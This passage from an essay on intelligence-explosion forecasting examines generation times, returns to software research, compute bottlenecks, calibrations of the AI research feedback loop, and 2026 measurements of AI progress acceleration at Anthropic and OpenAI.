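A falling doubling time is easy to mistake for a falling generation time, which is the length of one cycle. The doubling time equals the generation time divided by the number of times capability doubles in that cycle. A one-second cycle that doubles capability therefore has the same doubling time as a two-second cycle that quadruples it.

The system that squares its capability every six months shows that shrinking doubling times can be misleading. It doubles once in the first cycle, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. Its doubling time therefore falls from six months to three months, then to about six weeks, then to about three weeks. The times in Solomonoff's series also halve at each step, and they have a finite total. But the squaring system goes through twice as many doublings in each cycle as in the one before,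 so every cycle still takes six months and there is no end date.

Testing for a singularity therefore requires measuring how long an improvement takes to start producing further improvements, as well as recording capability over time, which can show doubling times shrinking. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model practises on tasks with checkable answers.

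### How short real cycles can get

The loops that improve AI run at very different speeds. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on today's chips, could take decades. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* finds the longest delays in chip production, because companies have to build new factories, and the shortest in software, where they only have to train new models. But improving a model's pretraining still takes months. Post-training adjusts an already pretrained model, so it avoids repeating the longest stage. The quickest loop, which Ord says takes seconds, changes only the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

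Even a loop that takes only a few seconds is unlikely to provide unlimited gains. If an agent keeps redesigning its own scaffold while the model inside stays the same, Ord expects it to improve somewhat and then level off. So this loop might come close to meeting the first condition of the theorem but fail the second. Chip-making and pretraining have more room for improvement, but their cycles are much harder to shorten.

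Running all the loops together doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the scaffold loop runs out of improvements until a new model arrives, and new models take at least a week to train. Capability then rises by a finite amount each week, however many times the scaffold changes, so it is finite on every date. A singularity would need at least one loop, or some combination of loops, that can keep getting faster without running out of gains.

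### Whether retraining blocks an explosion

Companies train each new generation of leading models from scratch. In 2025, training one took about three months, and companies released new ones every one to two years. Tom Davidson tentatively concluded in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that retraining would slow such an explosion without preventing it.

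He starts from a rough estimate that, once AI does all the research, software efficiency has to double about five times for the pace of software progress to double. He thinks the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training also has to take half as long. A company can achieve this by using a sixth doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation, and so in half the time, instead of training a more capable one.

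The pace therefore doubles after six doublings of software instead of five. This lowers the growth exponent *q* from 1.2 to about 1.17, so growth still accelerates. The effect is much bigger in the extreme case where a single doubling of software would be enough to double the pace. Retraining would then raise the number of doublings needed to two and lower *q* from 2 to 1.5.

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model in which AI takes over research suddenly, when software is already improving about ten times as fast as it was in 2025. In the model with retraining, half the computing power goes to research and half to training. The table shows how long software takes to reach infinity.

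| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run 30 days | With retraining, first run 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The last row also assumes a much faster start, with software initially doubling about every two weeks. Forethought finds that without such extreme assumptions, an explosion in under ten months is unlikely if training runs still take about 100 days when it begins. Retraining adds more time here than in the first argument because the spreadsheet starts with long training runs. If automation is gradual, companies will probably have shortened their runs before the fastest phase begins.

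These results include retraining and still reach infinity, but they don't contradict Ord's theorem, because neither has a shortest possible cycle. The first argument lets training time keep halving forever, and the spreadsheet retrains continuously. Davidson says retraining could slow progress much more if companies can't shorten the runs by spreading the work over enough chips at once.

The effect of a minimum training time depends on how long that minimum is. In Davidson's median case, training time halves with every six doublings of software efficiency. Getting from 100 days to one day takes nearly seven halvings, or about forty doublings of efficiency. A one-day minimum would have no effect until software was about a trillion times as efficient as at the start, and other limits might well stop progress first. A 30-day minimum would take effect once efficiency had risen about 1,400-fold.

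AI may also improve without retraining, through techniques that let an already trained AI system run on less compute or perform better. Davidson left these techniques out of his models, and he thinks large gains from them could make a very fast takeoff possible after all.

### Ceilings, floors and four phases

In practice, limits will slow growth long before capability becomes infinite. One such limit is a ceiling on capability itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict every chaotic system. Ord points out that an explosion could stop well below that level. The best possible design for silicon chips, or for neural networks, could be far short of what physics allows. Training data may also lack the information a system needs to learn certain skills.

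Progress could even stall because of weaknesses in the first system. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI agents, warns that a better agent isn't necessarily better at producing further improvements. Changes made in one round can also damage abilities gained earlier.

A floor on generation time has a different effect, because it limits how fast capability can grow but not how high it can go. When cycles can't get any shorter, a system that gains a fixed amount per cycle grows linearly, and one that gains a fixed percentage grows exponentially. Ord finds the second case quite plausible and describes an explosion in four phases:

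1. Human researchers drive exponential growth at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the cycles get shorter, so the growth rate rises and growth is super-exponential.
3. The cycles reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

For example, suppose that capability doubles every cycle. The first cycle takes a year, and each later one is 20% shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. Without that minimum, the cycle times would add up to five years and growth would be singular. With it, capability has grown 4,096-fold after twelve cycles, in month 56, and then doubles every month. At five years, it is about 65,000 times its starting level. If the ceiling is a billion times the starting level, the system could come close to it little more than a year later.

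In this example, the growth rate stops rising in month 56, when capability starts to grow 4,096-fold a year. Anyone who defined "runaway" as a rising growth rate would conclude that the runaway phase had ended just as the fastest growth began.

### Is non-singular growth the default?

Ord concludes that super-exponential growth without a singularity is "the default" once the model includes generation times. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that cites his work, allows a fairly direct test of that conclusion. It studies two variations on the economists' growth law, using a returns ratio *r* of about 1.39 for illustration.

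In the first variation, improvements arrive one at a time at random moments, and the average wait gets shorter as capability rises. As in the smooth law, the threshold is *r* = 1. Capability is certain to reach infinity if *r* is above 1 and cannot reach it otherwise. If each improvement doubles capability, the first wait averages 4.5 months and each later wait averages about 24% less than the one before, so the waits add up to 19 months on average. Progress in steps can therefore lead to a singularity, as Ord's theorem allows, if the waits can shrink without limit.

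Larger steps make the date harder to predict. When each improvement adds 1% to capability, the central 90% of outcomes fall between 15.5 and 17.9 months. When each one doubles capability, the range is 9.7 to 31.9 months.

The second variation supports Ord. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay between when an idea is discovered and when it strengthens the AI workforce. They prove that capability then stays finite on every date, however high the returns. If the delay is three months, the workforce for the next three months depends only on capability levels the system has already reached. Those levels are finite, so progress over that period is finite too, and the same argument applies to each later three-month period.

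The delay changes the timing of growth as well as its shape. With the illustrative values, capability in the model without a delay reaches infinity in just under 17 months. With a three-month delay, capability is only about ten times its starting level by then, and it passes a million-fold during the fourth year. Growth is still faster than exponential, and in the long run capability squares itself about every 6.4 months. The system approaches this pace gradually, so squaring from a thousandfold to a million-fold still takes about ten months.

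Li and colleagues note that their proof doesn't cover a system with an additional feedback channel that works instantly. Changes to a scaffold come closest to this, but even they take seconds, and their gains may run out. So Ord's claim that growth won't be singular looks sound for physical systems, since it requires only that cycles have some minimum length, however short.

Ord's claim that growth will be super-exponential needs more support. Once the cycles stop getting shorter, growth stays super-exponential only if the percentage gain per cycle keeps rising. It keeps rising in the delayed model when *r* is above 1, because each new generation adds research labour faster than ideas get harder to find. In his four-phase picture the percentage gain is constant, so the super-exponential phase ends when the cycles reach their minimum length. The better default depends on how strong the feedback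 is, which can't be determined from generation times.

For most forecasts, it is more useful to compare the length of a cycle with the doubling time. If cycles are much shorter than the doubling time, a smooth equation is a good approximation, and the fact that growth never actually becomes infinite makes little difference over the relevant range. If the two are similar, as with a three-month delay and a doubling time of about four and a half months, the smooth equation can be wrong by years. Anyone who forecasts an explosion within a year therefore has to state how long each training run takes and why the next one will be shorter.

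## Estimating whether the feedback is strong enough

Shorter cycles bring each improvement sooner, but the growth rate keeps rising only if the feedback is strong enough. In the economists' model of ideas, once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *r*, the returns to software research, has to be above 1 for this to happen.

Historical data can provide an estimate of *r*, because *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Good records of either are hard to find, and records of effort are especially poor.

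### Returns to software research

The best record comes from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers estimate how much Elo each change adds and count the tests they run. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho used this record to estimate *r* in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, they converted each gain into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. Using the number of tests to measure effort, they put *r* at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Two standard errors either side gives a range of roughly 0.5 to 1.1, so software like Stockfish would probably fall short of self-sustaining acceleration but might not.

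The number of tests is an awkward measure of effort here because it leaves out the hours developers spend thinking. If AI supplied far more thinking but no more tests, we couldn't use an *r* of 0.83 to predict how much faster the program would improve.

The same researchers also estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints) and SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once). The median estimate was above 1 in all four fields, but the data couldn't rule out values below 1. For each field, the researchers had only the average growth rate of efficiency over several years and a count of the people who had published on it. This is effectively one data point per field, so nobody can check whether the model fits. Two of the measures also don't match the model, which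 uses the computation needed to run a system. The vision data track the computation needed to train a system, and the reinforcement learning data track how much practice it needs.

Epoch AI gives the chess estimate the most weight, but still finds it very plausible that returns to software research exceed 1. For the American economy as a whole, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found a value of about 0.32, and Epoch AI's replication gave 0.25. Returns to research seem unusually high in software, but it is less clear whether they are high enough for AI self-improvement to run away.

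Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, reaches a more confident conclusion, that *r* probably exceeds 1. Eth and Davidson compared the growth of AI software efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers and judged that efficiency was probably growing faster. Their efficiency figures vary a lot by field. The computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For translation it halved every four to six months, and for the video game Dota every 25 days, but these two estimates cover shorter periods and use rougher methods.

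Forethought relied most on language models, which are the most likely basis for automated research. One study found that their training efficiency had doubled every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The study left out improvements made after pretraining, so eight months is probably too slow. Another analysis found that the cost of running a model of given quality had halved every 3.6 months, but some of that drop came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Forethought chose six months, roughly midway between the two estimates.

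The table shows what these doubling times imply for *r*. Its columns assume that research effort grows twofold or threefold a year, because estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that staff at leading AI companies grows two- to threefold a year.

| Time for efficiency to double | *r* if effort doubles every year | *r* if effort triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 0.86 | 0.54 |
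| 8 months | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 1.26 |
| 4 months | 3.0 | 1.9 |

Five of the eight values are above 1, which fits "probably", but the highest is more than five times the lowest. Staff counts include people who do no research and leave out academics whose ideas the companies use. If the wider field grew more slowly than the companies, the true *r* is higher than the table shows. But *r* is likely to be lower if effort should include chips for experiments. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and using that rate as the growth in effort gives an *r* of 1.16 for a six-month doubling time and 0.87 for an eight-month one.

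All of these estimates come from a period when hardware was improving about as fast as software. Epoch AI suggests that the two may be linked, since better hardware lets researchers try more complex algorithms. If so, some of the apparent return to research effort is actually a return to faster chips, and it would disappear if chips stopped improving. Epoch AI therefore does not regard its results as strong evidence that software alone could produce an explosion.

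### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no additional chips, most of them might spend their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

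How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is above 1, labour and chips are substitutes, so plentiful labour can make up for scarce chips. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits the whole process. The table assumes that both inputs matter equally at first and that the supply of chips is fixed.

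| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort after labour grows 100-fold | After labour grows a million-fold | Effect of a further 1% of labour after the 100-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times | 0.9% |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2.00 times | 0.01% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, additional thinking can at most double research effort. An *r* estimated while staff and chips were growing together would not reflect this limit, because neither input had yet run short.

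In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They used changes in the price of computing relative to researchers' pay. When computing gets cheaper, a company will shift its research towards chips much more if chips can easily replace people than if it needs both.

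Whitfill and Wu ran the analysis in two ways and got opposite answers. In their baseline version, which counts all research computing power alike, labour and chips are substitutes. The other version divides a company's computing power by the size of a leading training run to get the number of near-frontier experiments the company could run. In that version, labour and chips are complements. If a company's chips and the size of leading training runs both increase 100-fold, the company's experimental resources rise 100-fold in the baseline version and stay the same in the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

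The choice between the two versions depends on how large an experiment must be to be informative. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips can run a great many tests if small training runs reliably show what will work in large ones, but not if they have to try each idea at nearly full scale.

There is some evidence that scale matters. In a 2025 study, Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms for pretraining improved about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale, so some of the best ideas paid off mainly in very large runs. This may be partly because companies expected to have more chips every year and had little reason to search for methods that make the most of a small run. If the supply of chips were fixed, AI researchers might concentrate on such methods, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past data can't easily show how much of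 the gap this explains, because leading companies have never had to work for long without getting more chips.

Forethought suggests that better algorithms could get round the bottleneck by reducing the computation each experiment needs. If training a model to a given level of ability takes half as much computation, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that level. This helps if researchers can learn what they need from models at a fixed level of ability, but not if every experiment has to use as much computation as the newest model did, because better algorithms don't reduce that amount.

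### The 2026 calibration

Cunningham and colleagues' September 2026 calibration avoids choosing between these models by asking how much total research effort rises when AI improves, whatever the mechanism. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three numbers, the returns to research and two elasticities, exceeds 1. They work out two of these numbers and then ask how large the third would need to be.

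1. **Returns to research: about 1.** They take algorithmic efficiency as tripling every year. Staff and chips have each grown about threefold a year as well, so they assume that total research effort also tripled, and the ratio of the two growth rates is 1.
2. **Response of capability to efficiency: about 6.5.** Ten times the training compute adds about 15 points to the ECI, so each doubling adds about 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency does the same, which gives 6.5 on their exponential scale.
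3. **Threshold: about 15% per ECI point.** For the product to exceed 1, each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The third step is easier to see in terms of doublings. When *r* is 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles, just to keep the growth rate where it is. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, so those 4.5 points have to double research effort between them. (This compounds to nearly 17% a point. The figure of 15% is the logarithmic version, rounded.)

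For comparison, they estimate the actual effect from Anthropic's models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8, the ECI score rose by 16 points. When Sonnet came out, studies didn't clearly show that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported getting about four times as much done with Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points. By these estimates, the feedback loop has about 56% of the strength it needs.

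That percentage is very uncertain. The engineers' fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. The 16 points and the fourfold gain also come from different models. But the returns to research, *r*, could be much higher than 1. Anson Ho's newer estimate of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, which covers all kinds of software progress, is tenfold instead of threefold. If effort still tripled each year, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point, below the estimated 9%.

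The table shows the strength of the loop under different combinations, with the threshold at 1. The lowest value of *r* comes from chess.

| Returns to research (*r*) | Research effort up 4-fold over 16 points | Up 2-fold | Up 1.4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 2.1 | 1.18 | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Only one of the nine combinations passes, and it pairs the highest *r* with an uplift that is probably exaggerated. The calibration is reasonable evidence that the loop was below the threshold on average between early 2025 and mid-2026.

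Cunningham and colleagues are more cautious about the present, because the effect of each point on research productivity seems to be rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised it far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. An average over 16 points can't show such a trend. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold.

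OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that the models had become much more useful to its researchers. It also means research effort was probably growing faster than threefold a year, so anyone who estimates *r* from this period will need to divide by a larger number.

### Growth spurts

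Feedback that passes the threshold won't necessarily stay above it, because the parts of training that AI can't improve may end the rapid growth.

Suppose again that training involves two processes and AI can improve only one, but that this one initially uses 91% of the computation. Suppose also, with invented values, that each 1% gain in overall efficiency improves AI enough to speed up research on that process by 2%, and that each 1% gain in the process's own efficiency speeds up further research on it by 0.5%.

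| Efficiency of the AI-assisted process | Its share of the computation | Overall efficiency | Growth rate of overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 91% | 1 | 1 (start) |
| 3 | 77% | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 50% | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| 30 | 25% | 8.3 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 9% | 10 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10.9 | 0.04 |

The growth rate rises more than fivefold and then falls back to where it began, even though AI is better at research at the end than at the start. Overall efficiency can never improve more than 11-fold, because the other process keeps using the same amount of computation. An observer could distinguish the early rows from the beginning of an explosion only by knowing which parts of the process were improving and how much computation the rest were using.

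Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking whether a change works takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster, and less in designing new architectures. An experiment at METR on NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as fast as possible, shows how quickly easy gains can run out. Human contributors' labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. AI agents found their first improvements for much less, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The result comes from a single run on one small task.

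Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare this to apple-picking. An agent quickly picks the apples it can reach, and more time doesn't help it reach higher. A better model could reach higher, so each new release might bring a burst of progress followed by a lull.

The NanoGPT result is also relevant to a feedback channel that the calibration leaves out. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run AI, so the same chips can run more AI researchers. This could push the total feedback above the threshold even if the main loop alone is too weak. But this channel can't contribute much if agents stop finding improvements after spending a few thousand dollars.

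### Naam's wider gap

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he concludes that the feedback loop is too weak, by a factor of about five to ten, even to keep itself going. He expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has, but sees no sign that an explosion is near. He adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

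Naam's chart of the loop's strength cites Cunningham and colleagues' paper as its model, but the numbers in that paper imply that the loop would need to be only about 1.8 times stronger. Because the formula is the same, Naam's much wider gap must come from different inputs. The difference most likely comes from how much research effort rises when AI improves, which Cunningham and colleagues call the hardest number to measure.

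Their calibration gets this number from engineers' reports, but the same paper describes another method, based on spending. In this method, the effect of one ECI point is the product of two things:

- **The value of quality relative to quantity.** Older estimates of the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer imply a value of 0.15 to 0.3. One more ECI point is then worth about as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of the AI.
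- **The share of research spending that goes on running AI.** If companies spend their money efficiently, this share shows how much AI labour contributes to research at the margin. No company had published it when the paper came out.

If the share is 10%, each ECI point raises research effort by 1.5% to 3%. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.10 to 0.20. The loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to reach 1, the same range as Naam's.

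The survey method gives a similar answer after one correction. Cunningham and colleagues warn that research output rises by less than the uplift on people's own tasks, because labour is only one input to research, but they don't adjust the 9% for this. Researchers' pay has made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If labour has a weight of one third, fourfold and twofold gains in what people get done raise research effort only about 1.6-fold and 1.26-fold. The loop would then need to be about 5 or 11 times stronger, respectively.

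So a gap of five to ten follows from counting AI as one input among several, instead of treating engineers' reported uplift as a gain in research as a whole. It doesn't require assuming that ideas run out unusually fast. Counting AI this way seems better for 2025 and early 2026. The gap still depends on *r*, and at an *r* of 2.1 it would shrink to between about 2.4 and 4.9.

Naam has a further reason to think the true effect is small. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares benchmark-based forecasts with figures from inside OpenAI and Google on how long a task their models can complete. At 80% reliability, the METR time horizon estimated from a model's ECI score is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This is a serious problem for predicting when AI will be able to do a month of research unaided. It matters less for the strength of the loop,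 which depends on proportional changes. If real-world horizons were always one fortieth of the benchmark ones, both would double together. But Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which suggests that each new benchmark point represents a smaller practical gain than the last.

Some of his other arguments carry less weight here. According to the economics writer Noah Smith's summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they include that AI research has diminishing returns and that faster progress will take exponentially more money and computing power. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise found that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, and concluded that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find. These growing requirements are compatible with an *r* above 1, as in Thorstad's examples. They count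 against an explosion only if they grow faster than AI can add to research effort.

### Whether the gap is closing

The most direct reply to Naam is that the inputs are changing fast. On the spending method, with *r* at 1 and quality valued at 0.3, the loop would reach the threshold when running AI took up about half of a company's research spending. OpenAI reported 100-fold growth in a share of computing power, not of all spending, and that growth can't continue for long because a share can't exceed 100%. But going from a tenth of spending to half would take only a fivefold increase. If quality is valued at only 0.15, the loop would stay just below the threshold even if running AI took up the entire research budget.

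GovAI, an AI policy research centre, emphasises how quickly automation is spreading in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* By August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. GovAI argues that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to a field that now has thousands, and that the resulting feedback might overcome both diminishing returns and the slowdown from tasks that are hard to automate. But in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam doubts that large groups of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains.

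Which side is right again depends on the elasticity of substitution. If AI labour and chips for experiments are substitutes, AI's share of the research effort will rise as AI labour becomes plentiful, and the gap will close. If they are complements, AI's share will shrink towards zero, as in the last row of the earlier table, and the loop could get weaker even as the number of AI researchers grew rapidly. Whitfill and Wu's data support either answer, so a trend in automation can't show by itself that the gap will close.

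The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives another reason to distrust a measurement of today's feedback loop. In an essay that Smith quotes, he argues that AI research resembles mathematics and competitive programming, where AI systems can check their answers and practise thousands of times. In those fields, models went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. If AI research goes the same way, the effect of an ECI point could stay small for a long time and then rise steeply. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, though he has long argued that models are less useful at work because they lack basic abilities to learn.

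The comparison with mathematics is strongest for research that is easy to check. A computer can check a proof easily, but testing whether a new training method works at full scale may take weeks and many chips. Patel's argument is therefore a good reason to expect growth spurts, but not to expect an explosion unless small experiments predict full-scale results well enough.

### Experiments and data that would help

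Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that the debate needs experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues propose several. One is a randomised trial that measures how much more productive researchers become when they get a more capable model. Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Opus 4.7, so under the calibration the feedback at Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. A difference that small would be hard to detect because research productivity is erratic. A trial with models five points apart would give a clearer result, since the better model would have to more than double research productivity for the feedback to pass the threshold.

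A company could measure the compute bottleneck by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power for experiments. This would be expensive, though less so if AIs supplied the labour instead of people. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The survey may ask about too small a change. With labour and chips equally important at first, doubling the number of researchers would raise research effort by 33% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, a difference few managers could detect. Having ten times as many researchers would multiply effort by 1.8 in the first case and 4.3 in the second, so a question about a tenfold increase would be more informative, although managers would have less experience to draw on.

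Companies could also settle a good deal by publishing records they already have:

- How much computation they used to train each model since 2024, which would show how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing.
- How their research spending divides between staff, experiments, data and running AI, and how each part has changed. This would improve estimates of *r* and test the assumption behind a gap of five to ten.
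- How much efficiency new algorithms gain at several sizes of training run. Similar gains at every size would make the compute bottleneck less of a worry.
- What share of their technical advances AI produced.

Some of this has started to appear. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports the company's use of agents relative to the cost of its human labour, how its researchers divide their time, the experiments they run, and an ECI for its own models. The comparison with labour costs is the most relevant to Naam's estimate. Converting it into a share of research spending also requires knowing what the company spends on chips for experiments, because a laboratory where agents cost as much as people could still spend most of its budget on those chips.

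## Reading an observed speed-up

A more direct way to look for strong feedback is to check whether AI progress has sped up. Several measurements from 2026 indicate that it has, although Naam had earlier seen no acceleration. Inferring the shape of growth from these measurements is harder.

Because the ECI works like a logarithm, a straight line on it means exponential growth, and the slope is the growth rate. If the slope doubles once and then stays constant, growth is exponential both before and after the change. For growth to keep accelerating, the slope would have to keep rising.

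### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look at any company so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives its design and main numbers. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

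METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The published evidence is mostly about AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

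METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. With a speed-up of 1.9, that would mean AI added about 0.7 times Anthropic's old speed, and that Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old speed without it. METR called this guess substantially uncertain and thought other factors had played a part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration.

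Outsiders can't check the attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its rivals move faster. METR could say that its conclusions depended on this evidence but couldn't describe it. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it might not have settled the attribution.

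AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the qualifier "well-specified tasks". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that benchmarks of this kind favour answers a computer can check, which companies also train their models to produce. Salvaggio cites an experiment in which AI agents tackled research questions from unpublished conference papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they were bad at choosing hypotheses and at recognising that an approach had failed. The pace of work on checkable tasks could therefore have doubled while that kind of judgment improved much less.

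### Capability indexes and time horizons

Growth in the ECI had already sped up once. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, with the change in April 2024. Around that time, companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and put more effort into reinforcement learning. Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration and found none in one of them, an index built from a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML V2. That benchmark allows a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. So the acceleration may be largest on the kinds of task that companies train for.

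Growth in METR's time horizon has sped up too, but estimates of how much depend on the date at which the trend is split. Epoch AI puts the acceleration at 40% from October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. Anthropic reports that the doubling time fell from seven months to four, and *METR Time Horizons* reports a fall from seven to about three and a half. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to three and a half raises growth over a year from 3.3-fold to nearly 11-fold.

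A trend can be faster than it used to be without still accelerating. Anthropic illustrates its claim with three of its own models, released about a year apart, that could manage tasks of four minutes, an hour and a half, and twelve hours. Task length grew by a factor of about 22 between the first two models, doubling every 2.7 months, and by a factor of eight between the last two, doubling every four months. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, but these three don't show doubling times getting shorter.

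The test is also running out of hard tasks. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, near the top of what its tasks can measure. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* noted that the model's other scores implied a horizon of about 40 hours, while the longest task in the test took 30 hours. Beyond that length, the estimate depends on a handful of long tasks and the curve fitted to them, so a sudden flattening or leap could come from the test itself. The full title of METR's capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

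### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is a measure that doesn't run out of tasks. It is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before any reinforcement learning. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss on text from its own codebase, covering 13 models since GPT-3.5, and proposed that developers use the measure to compare their models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the record. On these lines, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

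That number isn't directly comparable with METR's factor of two, because equal steps in loss needn't be equal steps in ability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which the loss leaves out entirely, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

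Loss can also break from its trend when capability indices do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers observed this for OpenAI in 2026, using the ECI and METR's own capability index. They suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. This is only a hypothesis, from a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

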